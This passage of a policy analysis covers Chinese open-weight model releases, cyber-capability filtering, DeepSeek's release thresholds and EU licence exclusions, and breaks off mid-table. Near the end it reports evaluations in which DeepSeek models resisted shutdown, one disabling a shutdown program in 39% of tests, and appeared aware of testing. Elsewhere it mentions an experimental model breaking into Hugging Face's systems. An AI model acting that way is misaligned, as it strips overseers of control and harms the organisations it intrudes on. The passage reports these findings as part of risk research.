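Moonshot and Tencent have reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest open models, but CrowdStrike's October finding can't have been the original reason. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API six days before CrowdStrike published. Tencent launched Hy4 six days after, and that is far too little time to choose new training data and train a model on it. Ding and Anderson connect the changes to China's proposed export ban on AI attack tools, but that proposal appeared only a week before K3.1 Pro. Earlier attacks or private discussions with officials are more plausible influences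 on the training itself.

Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in Hong Kong in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm. In August, Z.ai had already reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before publishing the weights. Such warnings give defenders a head start without making the model less useful to them, but they only help with flaws that Z.ai finds and the organisations fix.

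The reductions in hacking ability may be modest. Moonshot reports that the public K3.1 Pro scores about 90% as high as the unrestricted version on an internal hacking test, before anyone tries to restore the lost ability.

### Whether users can train the abilities back in

A model that has learned something dangerous can be trained to refuse to discuss it, but people who have the weights can usually undo that training quickly. Leaving the material out of the original training data might work better, because then the model has no hidden knowledge to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this idea using knowledge related to biological weapons.

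"Deep Ignorance" trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, first filtering out text about dangerous biology for some of them. It then tested whether fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps could teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. These models remained substantially resistant throughout, while existing safeguards added after the main training had struggled to survive more than a few dozen steps. Filtering caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

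Those 300 million tokens were only about 0.05% of the original training data, so the experiment shows only that relearning was difficult within that limit. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. This weakness matters especially for hacking, because an AI agent can look things up while it works.

In a campaign that the security company Palo Alto Networks uncovered, a hacker's agent running on DeepSeek fetched publicly available attack code from the internet. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) reports that none of the agent's autonomous attacks succeeded, while the hacker succeeded three times by hand. Access to attack code was clearly not enough for that agent, but a better model might have used it more effectively.

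Later work suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford filtered individual medical tokens, rather than whole documents, out of the training data for models of very different sizes. On medical text, their largest filtered model performed about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. But that model was far smaller than Hy4, and medicine was only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

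Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology. It relies heavily on general programming skill, which developers want to keep, and a model that can find software flaws in order to fix them can also do part of an attacker's work. Tencent and Alibaba both deliberately kept defensive security data, so we can't infer from the results in biology and medicine how well their filtering would hold up against hacking.

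In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI trained the company's open model gpt-oss to solve hacking challenges, to see how dangerous a determined user could make it. The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which the company rated below its "High" level of cyber risk. This suggests that a model's general ability limits what retraining can achieve. But open models have improved greatly since then, so the result offers little reassurance about a model like K3.1 Pro.

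K3.1 Pro also differs from the *Deep Ignorance* models in that Moonshot built it from Kimi K3, which had already completed its initial training and whose weights are public. Removing cybersecurity data from the later training could limit new skills, but it would not erase what Kimi K3 had already learned. Hy4 would be a closer match if Tencent filtered its data from the beginning.

The computing power needed for retraining is unlikely to stop a state-backed group. Fine-tuning K3.1 Pro on as many tokens as the *Deep Ignorance* researchers used would take roughly

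6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is about a hundred-thousandth of the compute in the largest Chinese training runs. No one knows whether it would restore the missing abilities, and the group would also need good training data, expertise and enough hardware to load the model. Small criminal groups would find those obstacles much harder to overcome. But they could use DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which already scores higher than the public K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's hacking test and costs much less to run.

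Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that filtering strikes "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but cannot remove all the risk. That seems right for now, because filtering makes misuse less convenient, but the evidence that it withstands determined retraining comes mostly from small models and subjects other than cyberattacks.

### Two earlier alarms over Llama

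Meta faced concerns about misuse long before it closed its flagship models. In February 2023 it offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone posted them online about a week later. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, criticising Meta's safeguards and warning that people could use the model for fraud, malware and harassment. In July, Meta responded to the wider interest in its models by releasing Llama 2 more openly and allowing most companies to use it commercially.

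The senators were worried mainly about what might happen. They could not point to a major attack that depended on LLaMA, and their letter did not oblige Meta to change its policy. The leak had already made the first model available to anyone, so withholding Llama 2 would only have kept people from getting a better one.

The second alarm had a clearer connection to a foreign military. In November 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Pomfret and Pang, Reuters) reported that researchers had built a tool called ChatBIT on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers, some of whom worked at institutes under the Chinese army's main research academy, used about 100,000 records of military dialogue to adapt the model for gathering and processing military intelligence.

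Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce that against the researchers who built ChatBIT. It called the use unauthorised and said a single outdated model mattered little given how much China was investing in AI. Within days, Meta said it would make Llama available to American national security agencies, and it published another open model in December. The researchers had described their work in a paper, so there was little doubt about which model they used. But nobody showed that ChatBIT had caused harm, and the researchers could probably have built something similar on a Chinese model.

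### What would make an incident lead to closure

The Llama cases and the attacks of 2026 suggest that an incident would need clear attribution, very large harm and evidence that a closed model would not have worked equally well for the attackers. Each incident so far has lacked at least one of these.

| Episode | Evidence linking the model to misuse | Known harm | Could attackers have used something else? |
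|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA leak, 2023 | Clear leak, no major attack shown | None established | Not tested |
| Military use of Llama, 2024 | Researchers' own paper | None established | Probably another open model |
| Four hacking groups, 2026 | Attackers' exposed servers | Break-ins at health and government bodies | Yes, they mostly used Claude |
| Vapor Panda, 2026 | Transcripts recovered by CrowdStrike | Nine confirmed intrusions, about 140 suspected | Probably a closed model |

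To attribute an attack clearly, investigators would have to identify the model as well as the attackers. They would need to show that the attackers ran downloaded weights, and ideally that they had changed them in a way no online service would allow. Confirmation from victims or several governments would also matter, since a Chinese developer could easily dismiss the findings of one American security company.

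The harm would probably have to be much greater than in the attacks reported so far. ARTEX users stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, and hackers in another attack gained access to the systems of more than 2,250 customers through the backup service ConnectWise. These attacks were serious, but large breaches happened before AI agents were common. The Chinese group Salt Typhoon had compromised at least eight American telecommunications companies by December 2024, about nineteen months before ARTEX was published. A long disruption to hospitals or electricity supplies would put far more pressure on governments.

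Investigators would find it hardest to show that a closed model would not have worked. The best closed models are usually at least as capable as the best open ones, so investigators would need evidence about access, such as records of attackers failing to get past a closed model's safeguards and then succeeding with an open model. Some groups have used Claude, a closed model, which makes the claim harder to argue in general, but it could still be true of a particular attack.

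A government's response to a cyberattack may depend as much on who is harmed as on how much harm is done. Vapor Panda used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and its reported victims were outside China. Attacks on other countries' foreign ministries give Chinese regulators less reason to restrict DeepSeek than an attack on Chinese banks would. American officials have little power over what DeepSeek publishes, and they see benefits in open models. In August, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

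Open models can help defenders when closed ones refuse. After an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate because hosted models had blocked the work. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* uses this case to argue that governments should punish harmful conduct instead of banning code. The incident doesn't show that open models help defenders more than attackers, but it gives developers a reason to keep releasing their models' weights.

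A frightened government might still act on weaker evidence. The United States restricted Claude Fable 5 in June without publicly linking it to a major attack. An incident that meets all these conditions may also become more likely, because attacks by AI agents are increasing quickly. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 in September and 126 in October by the time it reported on Vapor Panda.

Withdrawing a model that has already been released would achieve little, even after a serious attack. When the developer of ARTEX withdrew its code on 8 October after reports of abuse, copies kept circulating, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed online. A developer under pressure after a serious attack would therefore be more likely to hold back its next model, or remove some of that model's hacking abilities, than to stop publishing weights altogether.

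## DeepSeek's capability thresholds for publishing weights

On 3 December 2026, five weeks after CrowdStrike's report, DeepSeek published a policy on when it would keep a model's weights private. It would decide by comparing the model's dangerous abilities with those of other companies' models and, for stronger models, with a set of red lines. The strictest rule would apply only once DeepSeek had caught up with the world's best models in a dangerous ability. By the next day the document was gone from DeepSeek's website, so it is unclear whether the policy still stands.

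### A policy online for about a day

The 12-page document summarises an internal policy on what DeepSeek calls systemic risks. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) describes the four it covers:

- large-scale cyberattacks
- chemical and biological weapons, if a model makes them easier to develop, obtain or use
- harmful manipulation of large numbers of people or of important decision-makers
- loss of human control over an AI system

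DeepSeek would decide separately whether to publish a model's weights and whether to offer it through its website and API. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that approval for the API would not authorise a download. DeepSeek could therefore sell access to a model while keeping its weights private, as Alibaba does with Qwen4-Max. Inc. Russia notes that this could make business customers more dependent on DeepSeek's cloud service.

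A new ethics committee would oversee the policy. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and teams such as safety, law and product, and can invite outside experts when necessary. Only DeepSeek employees are therefore guaranteed seats on the committee that judges the company's releases.

DeepSeek's policy repeated its commitment to open weights, but some developers took it as a sign that the company might stop releasing them. On 4 December 观察者网 noticed that the document had gone, and had to rely on copies others had saved. DeepSeek does not appear to have explained the removal or put up a new version. It may have found a mistake, published too early or changed its mind, but there is no good evidence for any of these. The rest of this account describes the policy as first published.

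The four risks closely match those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which can also require companies to publish a summary of their safety framework. European rules probably influenced the document, but none of the press accounts quotes DeepSeek citing them as a reason. Much of the policy also has Chinese origins. China's 2023 rules on ethics reviews set the same minimum of seven committee members, and DeepSeek based its red lines on a Chinese framework. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026) links the policy to a September revision of China's official AI safety guidance, which warned that the most powerful models might bypass their safeguards and resist shutdown.

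### Three levels set by other companies' models

DeepSeek would give each new model a level in each of the four risk areas. A model could be mediocre overall and still reach the highest level in hacking.

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, safety measures and committee approval |
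| L3 | At or above the frontier | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin |

*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) says the L2 safety measures should preferably still work after people download the model. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data might qualify, but a filter on DeepSeek's servers would not. DeepSeek would also consider releasing L2 models in stages. Yicai Global reports that L3 weights need the committee's approval as well, though 程 mentions approval only for L2.

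If DeepSeek judged the remaining risk unacceptable, it would not go ahead with the release. It could then pause, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Moonshot and Tencent have already done the last of these, weakening their models' hacking abilities before publishing them.

DeepSeek would test models without the safeguards it runs on its own servers, such as filters that block dangerous requests, because those safeguards do not come with the weights. 程 lists this test as a condition for L2, while TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes it as a requirement for every open-weight candidate. The second version makes more sense, since any published model can run without DeepSeek's safeguards.

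DeepSeek's current flagship would probably be at L1. Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, tested the August version of V4 Pro and found its dangerous abilities below those of the leading open and closed models in all five areas it examined, according to Techkoll's *Deepseek lät externt bolag testa om flaggskeppet V4 Pro kan undkomma mänsklig* (2026). Under the policy, DeepSeek could have published that model after an ordinary assessment.

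DeepSeek's smaller V4.1 Flash is closer to the L2 threshold, at least in hacking, where it beat the public Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test. If V4.1 Flash is the best open model in that area and DeepSeek counts its own models in the comparison, any successor that hacks at least as well would start at L2 and need the committee's approval, even if it were far behind the best closed models.

### How the levels move

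Because the levels depend on other companies' models, a model's level can change while DeepSeek is deciding whether to publish it. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best model of any kind scores 80. DeepSeek has just trained a model that scores 82.

| Event | Best open model | Frontier | Level of DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek finishes training | 60 | 80 | L3 |
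| A rival launches a closed model that scores 90 | 60 | 90 | L2 |
| Another developer publishes weights that score 84 | 84 | 90 | L1 |

DeepSeek's model would be equally useful to an attacker in all three rows. The drop to L1 is still reasonable, because an attacker who can download a model that scores 84 gains little from one that scores 82. The drop from L3 to L2 is harder to defend, because a stronger closed model does not make new downloadable weights harmless. Attackers can use closed models too, but they have to get past the developer's safeguards and risk losing their accounts.

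Waiting can therefore take the place of making a model safer. China's draft export controls create a similar incentive with their top-ten ranking test.

Restraint by other companies has the opposite effect, because it slows the rise of the thresholds. If Moonshot and Tencent keep weakening the hacking abilities of their open models, DeepSeek's models will reach the L2 threshold for hacking sooner. If the best closed models improved more slowly, DeepSeek's would also reach L3 sooner. 观察者网 reports that Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to work on safeguards. If other leading developers also slowed down, DeepSeek could reach L3 without speeding up.

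The L3 line also depends on how DeepSeek measures closed models. It can test its own model without safeguards, but its rivals' models may refuse parts of a hacking test, which would make them look weaker than they are. DeepSeek's model would then reach L3 too early. The line would be much higher if DeepSeek used results for unrestricted versions that only a few partners can access. It is unclear from the press accounts which results DeepSeek would use.

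### If every developer adopted the rule

A model at L1 in hacking is by definition worse at hacking than the best open model, so publishing it cannot extend what open models can do in that area. If every developer followed DeepSeek's rule, open models could become more dangerous only through releases at L2 or L3, and the outcome would depend mainly on how often the companies' committees approved those releases.

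Suppose the frontier in a risk area stands at 80 and gains 2 points a month on a scale with no upper limit, while the best open model scores 68. The lag in that area is six months:

(80 − 68) ÷ 2 = 6 months

The same three levels could produce very different lags between the frontier and the best open model, depending on how committees decide on L2 releases. If every committee refused every L2 release, after a year the frontier would be at 104 and the best open model still at 68, a lag of 18 months. If they approved every one, developers could publish models just below the frontier, and the lag could shrink to almost nothing.

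A single developer outside the arrangement could change this by publishing a model that scored 90. Every other developer could then treat models scoring below 90 as L1. Cautious developers could publish more dangerous models than before without their committees' approval, and they would have a reason to let a less cautious competitor go first.

If every developer joined, one would have to obtain the first L2 approval before the others could follow at L1. That developer would pay for the extra tests and take the blame if something went wrong, while its competitors would get an easier release. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro when the model was far ahead of other open models on general benchmarks, so some companies clearly think the attention is worth having.

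None of this would stop open models from improving at ordinary work. A developer could publish the best open model for office tasks at L1 if it had weakened the model enough in all four risk areas. Weakening it may be feasible for biological weapons but would be harder for hacking, which overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

### Red lines that do not depend on competitors

DeepSeek's red-line analysis could set a firmer limit, because it is meant to measure a model against an unacceptable kind of harm. 观察者网 reports that DeepSeek based it on version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. The analysis covers five red lines across the four risk areas and defines each danger by the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat and the abilities needed to cause the harm.

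A red line for hacking might describe a small criminal group with little expertise (the threat source) attacking hospitals that have ordinary defences (the setting). The dangerous ability would be breaking into the hospitals' systems from start to finish without expert help. DeepSeek would then test whether its model, without the server safeguards, comes close to giving the group that ability. The result would not depend on how the model ranks against other models.

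The first version of the framework, from 2025, also had yellow lines as early warnings. Developers could deploy models below the yellow lines (the green zone) with routine precautions, while models between the yellow and red lines (the yellow zone) needed stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model crossed a red line, developers had to suspend its development, deployment or both. When Shanghai AI Laboratory applied that version to a range of models in July 2025, none crossed a red line, but most reached the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation.

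In the earlier example, suppose the red line corresponds to a score of 90 and DeepSeek wants a margin of 5 points. It could publish the model that scores 82, even at L3, but not one that scores 88. A new closed model that scored 95 would move the model that scores 88 from L3 to L2 without making it any safer, so the red-line analysis should still count against publishing it.

But if another company published a model that scored 89, DeepSeek's model at 88 would fall to L1, where the policy does not require a red-line analysis. Only the general rule against releases with unacceptable risk would still apply. How much that rule helps depends on what DeepSeek counts as its own contribution to the risk. DeepSeek promises to estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm, the uncertainty of the estimate, and the release's marginal and cumulative contributions.

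A marginal estimate would favour publishing the model at 88, since a slightly stronger one is already available. The cumulative estimate matters because many small steps can add up. Ten releases that each made an attack 3% more likely to succeed than the one before would together raise its chances by about 34%:

1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34

Each developer could truthfully call its own step small. If DeepSeek gave real weight to the cumulative total, it could refuse the next step even at L1, but the press accounts do not explain how it would balance the two estimates.

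DeepSeek says its red lines are based mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still at an early stage, according to Actualno. That is hard to avoid, since nobody can run an experiment to find out how good at hacking a model has to be before criminals could use it to shut down a hospital system. So two careful committees could set the same red line at quite different capability levels.

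### How Meta and OpenAI made similar decisions

In February 2025, Meta set thresholds for its own releases in its *Frontier AI Framework*. It identified catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, worked out scenarios that could lead to them, and asked how much a model would help someone carry one out. A model was "high" risk if it would help significantly with a scenario but not make the whole of it possible. Meta would limit access to such a model to a core research team until Meta had reduced the danger. A model was "critical" risk if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out a scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk enough. Meta would stop developing such a model.

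The word "uniquely" makes part of Meta's test relative as well. If attackers could already cause the same catastrophe with existing tools, a new model would not uniquely enable it. But Meta compares the new model with every tool an attacker might have, not just the best open model. Meta also starts with a particular harm, whereas DeepSeek would rank models first and consider particular harms afterwards.

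Meta revised the framework in April 2026 as the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adding loss of control to the risks it assesses. Meta delayed opening Muse Spark by six months rather than keeping it closed permanently, and it may have had commercial reasons for waiting anyway.

In August 2025, OpenAI ran a tougher test on a single release, gpt-oss, by retraining it to do harm. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues first trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. They then trained one version to search the web and solve problems related to creating biological threats, and another to solve hacking challenges by writing and running code.

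The biology version, like the hacking one, did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which the company had rated below "High" risk in both areas. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with existing open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these models came close to the retrained gpt-oss, even though it had no special training, so releasing gpt-oss would add only slightly to what people could already download. OpenAI used both findings in deciding to publish gpt-oss.

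| Approach | Comparison with other models | Limit based on harm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's policy | Determines the level and the checks required | Red lines, with a safety margin at L3 |
| Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory | Not used to set the lines | Red lines |
| Meta's 2025 framework | Considers what existing tools already allow | Catastrophic outcomes |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss test | Checks whether the release adds much to existing open models | OpenAI's "High" risk level |

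OpenAI's test is much more demanding than running a model without its server filters. An unfiltered model may still refuse to help because it was trained to, and it may lack skills that an attacker could add. Press accounts of DeepSeek's policy don't mention testing models after deliberately retraining them to be harmful. Without that step, DeepSeek could find a comfortable safety margin that someone with the right data could eliminate in a few days.

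Even OpenAI's result holds only for the methods its researchers tried. Attackers may find better ones later, and the weights will still be available when they do. Allowing for such improvements is a good reason to keep a safety margin, so the margin should probably be larger for published weights than for a model the developer can withdraw.

### Whether outsiders can check the margin

DeepSeek would document the L3 safety margin internally. A company with a strong commercial reason to publish could set the margin too small, and its staff committee might accept it. Outsiders could not tell from the word "margin" how difficult DeepSeek's test was or how far below the red line it had decided to stay.

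The record of Chinese developers supports this worry. Actualno reports that in October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for only about 31 of them (3.6%). A year earlier, Digitimes relayed a newspaper report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks without disclosing what it covered.

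The new policy would improve on that. DeepSeek promises to publish a model card (a document describing the model and how the company tested it) with every general-purpose release. The card would summarize the test results and the reasons for publishing the model. Readers could challenge those reasons, though a summary might omit details they would need to repeat the analysis.

The best reply to the objection is that outsiders can also test the weights. They can run a downloaded model without DeepSeek's permission, remove its refusals and retrain it as OpenAI retrained gpt-oss. If DeepSeek claimed a large margin for a model that was in fact dangerous, independent researchers could show the mistake. They could do far less with a closed model, because its developer controls their access.

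Some of this testing already happens. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to assess V4 Pro. Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed and ran the tests, that DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings, and that the fee did not depend on them. Still, Concordia isn't a complete outsider, because it helped write the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines and has a formal cooperation agreement with the company.

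Concordia was willing to report unwelcome results. Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI* reports that V4 Pro had only limited abilities to copy itself or deceive its developers, but sometimes resisted attempts to shut it down. Concordia found the August version considerably safer than the April one, but warned that the improvement depended on the model's built-in protections, which skilled people could bypass.

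Another Beijing firm, Fangcun AI, ran tests in which it warned V4.1 Flash about a shutdown, and the model disabled the shutdown program in 39% of them. The rate fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, according to Ynet's *גם בסין מתחילים לדאוג* (2026). Fangcun also cautioned that the model often seemed to notice it was being tested, so it might behave differently in ordinary use. Both DeepSeek and outsiders face this problem even when they have the weights.

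The reply's weakness is that Concordia published its assessment of V4 Pro in late November, more than three months after the August version came out. If Concordia had found that the model crossed a red line, DeepSeek could not have recalled the copies already downloaded. The finding might have made DeepSeek more careful with its next model, but the dangerous model would have stayed in the open comparison group, making it easier for later models to qualify as L1.

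Independent testers would be more useful if they examined a model before the developer published it. Tencent had Fangcun and the safety company Alice assess Hy4 before releasing the weights. DeepSeek could let outside testers see its red-line analysis and the unreleased weights without publishing details that would help attackers. Its committee may invite outside experts, but the reported policy does not require it to.

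Outsiders also cannot use testing after release to tell whether DeepSeek was too cautious or used safety as an excuse to keep a profitable model to itself. They would not have the withheld model's weights, and DeepSeek promises a model card only when it releases a model. If DeepSeek sold the model through its API, researchers could test some of its abilities, but not how it would behave without its safeguards or after harmful retraining.

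## Models and licences withheld from the European Union

A developer can publish a model's weights but deny one region the right to use them, as Meta and Tencent began doing to the European Union in 2024. Each company either blamed European regulation or appeared to fear it. Yet both released models without regional limits in 2026, just as the Union's enforcement powers over AI models were taking effect.

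### How Meta excluded European firms

Meta withholds the rights to use, copy and modify its multimodal Llama 3.2 models, which handle images or other media as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. This exclusion is in Meta's separate *Use Policy*, which the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) incorporates by reference. The main text of the licence describes the same rights as "worldwide".

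Europeans could still use the small text-only models in Llama 3.2. The exclusion mattered more when Meta repeated it for Llama 4 in April 2025, because both models released accepted images, so European firms had no right to use either.

People in the Union may still use products that contain these models. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that a company based elsewhere can sell such products to Europeans and have developers in its European office work on them. An engineer in Berlin could therefore adapt Llama 4 for an employer in Boston, but not for a German company or her own project.

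### Tencent's wider exclusion

Tencent's licences for its Hunyuan models excluded whole territories, wherever the user's company was based. Its January 2025 licence for Hunyuan 3D 2.0, a model that generates three-dimensional objects, granted rights everywhere except the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea (Tencent, 2025). The licence also prohibited using or displaying the model's output there. An American studio could make a 3D character with the model but could not show the character to customers in France.

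This left some users unsure what they could do with their own work. In the forum thread *Hunyuan License?*, Arunderan asked whether someone in the Union could post HunyuanVideo output on YouTube. Tencent's terms are not reassuring on this point, although the company claims no rights in users' output in the 3D licence.

Tencent has applied the exclusion to a text model as well as to image and video models. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out in November 2024 that the company gave users in the Union no rights to Hunyuan-Large. In September 2025, its licence for an image generator still excluded all three territories (Tencent, 2025).

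### Most of the 2026 releases drop the exclusions

Tencent released *Hy3-preview* under its own community licence in April 2026, but in July it released the finished model, Hy3, under Apache 2.0, which grants worldwide rights. On the discussion page for *Hy3*, a user in the Union thanked the company for removing the "EU license blocks". Tencent's latest flagship is also under Apache 2.0, according to *Hy4 Preview*.

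| Release | Licence | Who lacks rights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, September 2024 | Meta's own | People and firms based in the EU, multimodal models only |
| HunyuanVideo, December 2024 | Tencent's own | Users in the EU, UK and South Korea |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Meta's own | People and firms based in the EU |
| HunyuanImage 3.0, September 2025 | Tencent's own | Users in the EU, UK and South Korea |
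| Hy3, July 2026 | Apache 2.0 | No one |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Moonshot's own | No regional exclusion reported |
| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Apache 2.0 | No one |
| Hy4, November 2026 | Apache 2.0 | No one |

Meta has also moved to Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer, but it has not lifted the EU exclusion on the older Llama models. The evidence for Kimi K3 is weaker. The conditions reported in the press for its successor, K3.1 Pro, depend on a company's revenue and the size of its product, not its location. But press summaries could easily miss an exclusion in a separate policy, which is where Meta put its own.

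### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act is the Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Since August 2025 it has placed four duties on companies that offer new general-purpose models, the broad category that includes large language models:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build products on the model
- have a policy for complying with European copyright law
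- publish a summary of the content used for training

Developers of open models are exempt from the first two requirements. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission interprets this narrowly in its guidelines of July 2025. Apache 2.0 qualifies, but a licence that requires large users to obtain separate permission does not, which rules out Llama and probably Kimi K3.1 Pro.

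Even an Apache-licensed model loses the exemption if it poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in China's draft export controls. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

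The best open models are already around this line. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, a model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters would reach it after

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens

Kimi K3 would reach the threshold after 16 trillion training tokens, little more than half of what Z.ai used for GLM-5, so it is very likely above the threshold. Hy4, with 49 billion active parameters, would reach it after about 34 trillion tokens. GLM-5 is below it.

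Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, the maximum would be nearly $5 billion, based on its 2024 revenue. Models already on the European market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

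### Data protection and Meta's photographs

Meta announced its first exclusion in July 2024, more than a year before those duties began. A spokesperson blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*. The more specific worry at the time was privacy law. Regulators had objected to Meta training models on data from its social networks, and *Meta Withholds Models From Europe*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cites an Axios report that Meta wanted to avoid penalties under that law.

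The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a lawful basis for using personal data, including when it trains a model on people's posts and photographs. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover, compared with 3% under the AI Act for providers of general-purpose models. If a regulator ordered a company to delete an unlawfully trained open model, the copies that others had downloaded would remain.

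Privacy law explains Meta's choice of models better than the AI Act does. Meta trained the text-only Llama 3.1 405B on more than 15 trillion tokens, which puts it well above the systemic-risk line:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Europeans could still use that model. Llama 4 Scout, which Meta withheld, had only 17 billion active parameters and was trained on about 40 trillion tokens, using roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If Meta had mainly feared the strictest part of the AI Act, it would have had more reason to withhold the older model. Withholding models that handle images makes more sense for a company whose social networks hold billions of users' photographs.

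But The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models* reports that Meta attributed the Llama 4 exclusion to "regulatory uncertainties" surrounding the AI Act. That was a reasonable description in April 2025, because the Commission had not yet published its guidelines or the final code of practice that developers could follow to show compliance.

### Whether regulation forced the exclusions

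Developers can argue that the same rule is much riskier for an open release, because they cannot correct or withdraw downloaded weights after a regulator complains.

Critics reply that other developers faced the same rules and stayed. When Meta excluded European firms from Llama 4, those firms could still use Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, both of which accepted images. Google and the French company Mistral later signed the code of practice, while Meta refused. Others objected less to the exclusion than to Meta calling the model open source. In the Open Source Initiative forum discussion *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, one participant complained that Llama 4 excluded Europeans and asked people to stop calling it open source.

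These examples show that open releases remained possible under the law, but they are weaker evidence that complying is cheap. Google already had lawyers and staff dealing with European regulators. A small Chinese developer may have stayed because it has few assets in the Union and doesn't expect to pay a fine. Leading Chinese companies have also published few safety results, which suggests that some of the developers who stayed may not be doing everything the Act requires.

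The AI Act explains Tencent's exclusions poorly. The United Kingdom has no comparable AI law, although its data-protection rules are very similar to the Union's. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, months before Tencent dropped the exclusion. Tencent also dropped it only weeks before the Commission could begin imposing fines. Tencent may have decided by then that it could comply, but it gives no reason in its licences for adding or dropping the exclusion.

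Competition is a plausible reason for the reversal. Tencent was trying to win developers who could already use Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek models without excluding their European customers. Tencent's announcement of Hy3's worldwide availability also lists a South Korean company, Cafe24, among the partners offering the model. A licence that excluded South Korea would have made that partnership awkward.

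Regulation probably influenced both companies, and privacy law was the most likely cause in Meta's case. But the exclusions were choices about how much legal risk to take, and the companies changed those choices while the law stayed in place.

### What a European company can lawfully use

Excluding a region from a release does not make the best open-weight models any less capable, and it does not keep the files out of that region. When Meta's multimodal Llama 3.2 models came out, Durner noted in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that Hugging Face blocked downloads in the European Union. But anyone elsewhere could copy the weights and pass them on.

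A hobbyist might ignore the licence without much risk, but a company has more to lose because its customers may require proof that it has the right to use its software, and the developer could sue. The developer might not win, since European courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, but few companies would want to rely on that when building a product. IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* notes that firms in the Union also cannot sell customised training for the models, which cuts off local support.

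Suppose a machinery maker in Stuttgart wants a model that can read technical drawings. The drawings are confidential, so it wants to run the model on its own servers and fine-tune it on past orders. In December 2026 its options might look like this:

| Option | Can the firm lawfully run and fine-tune it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
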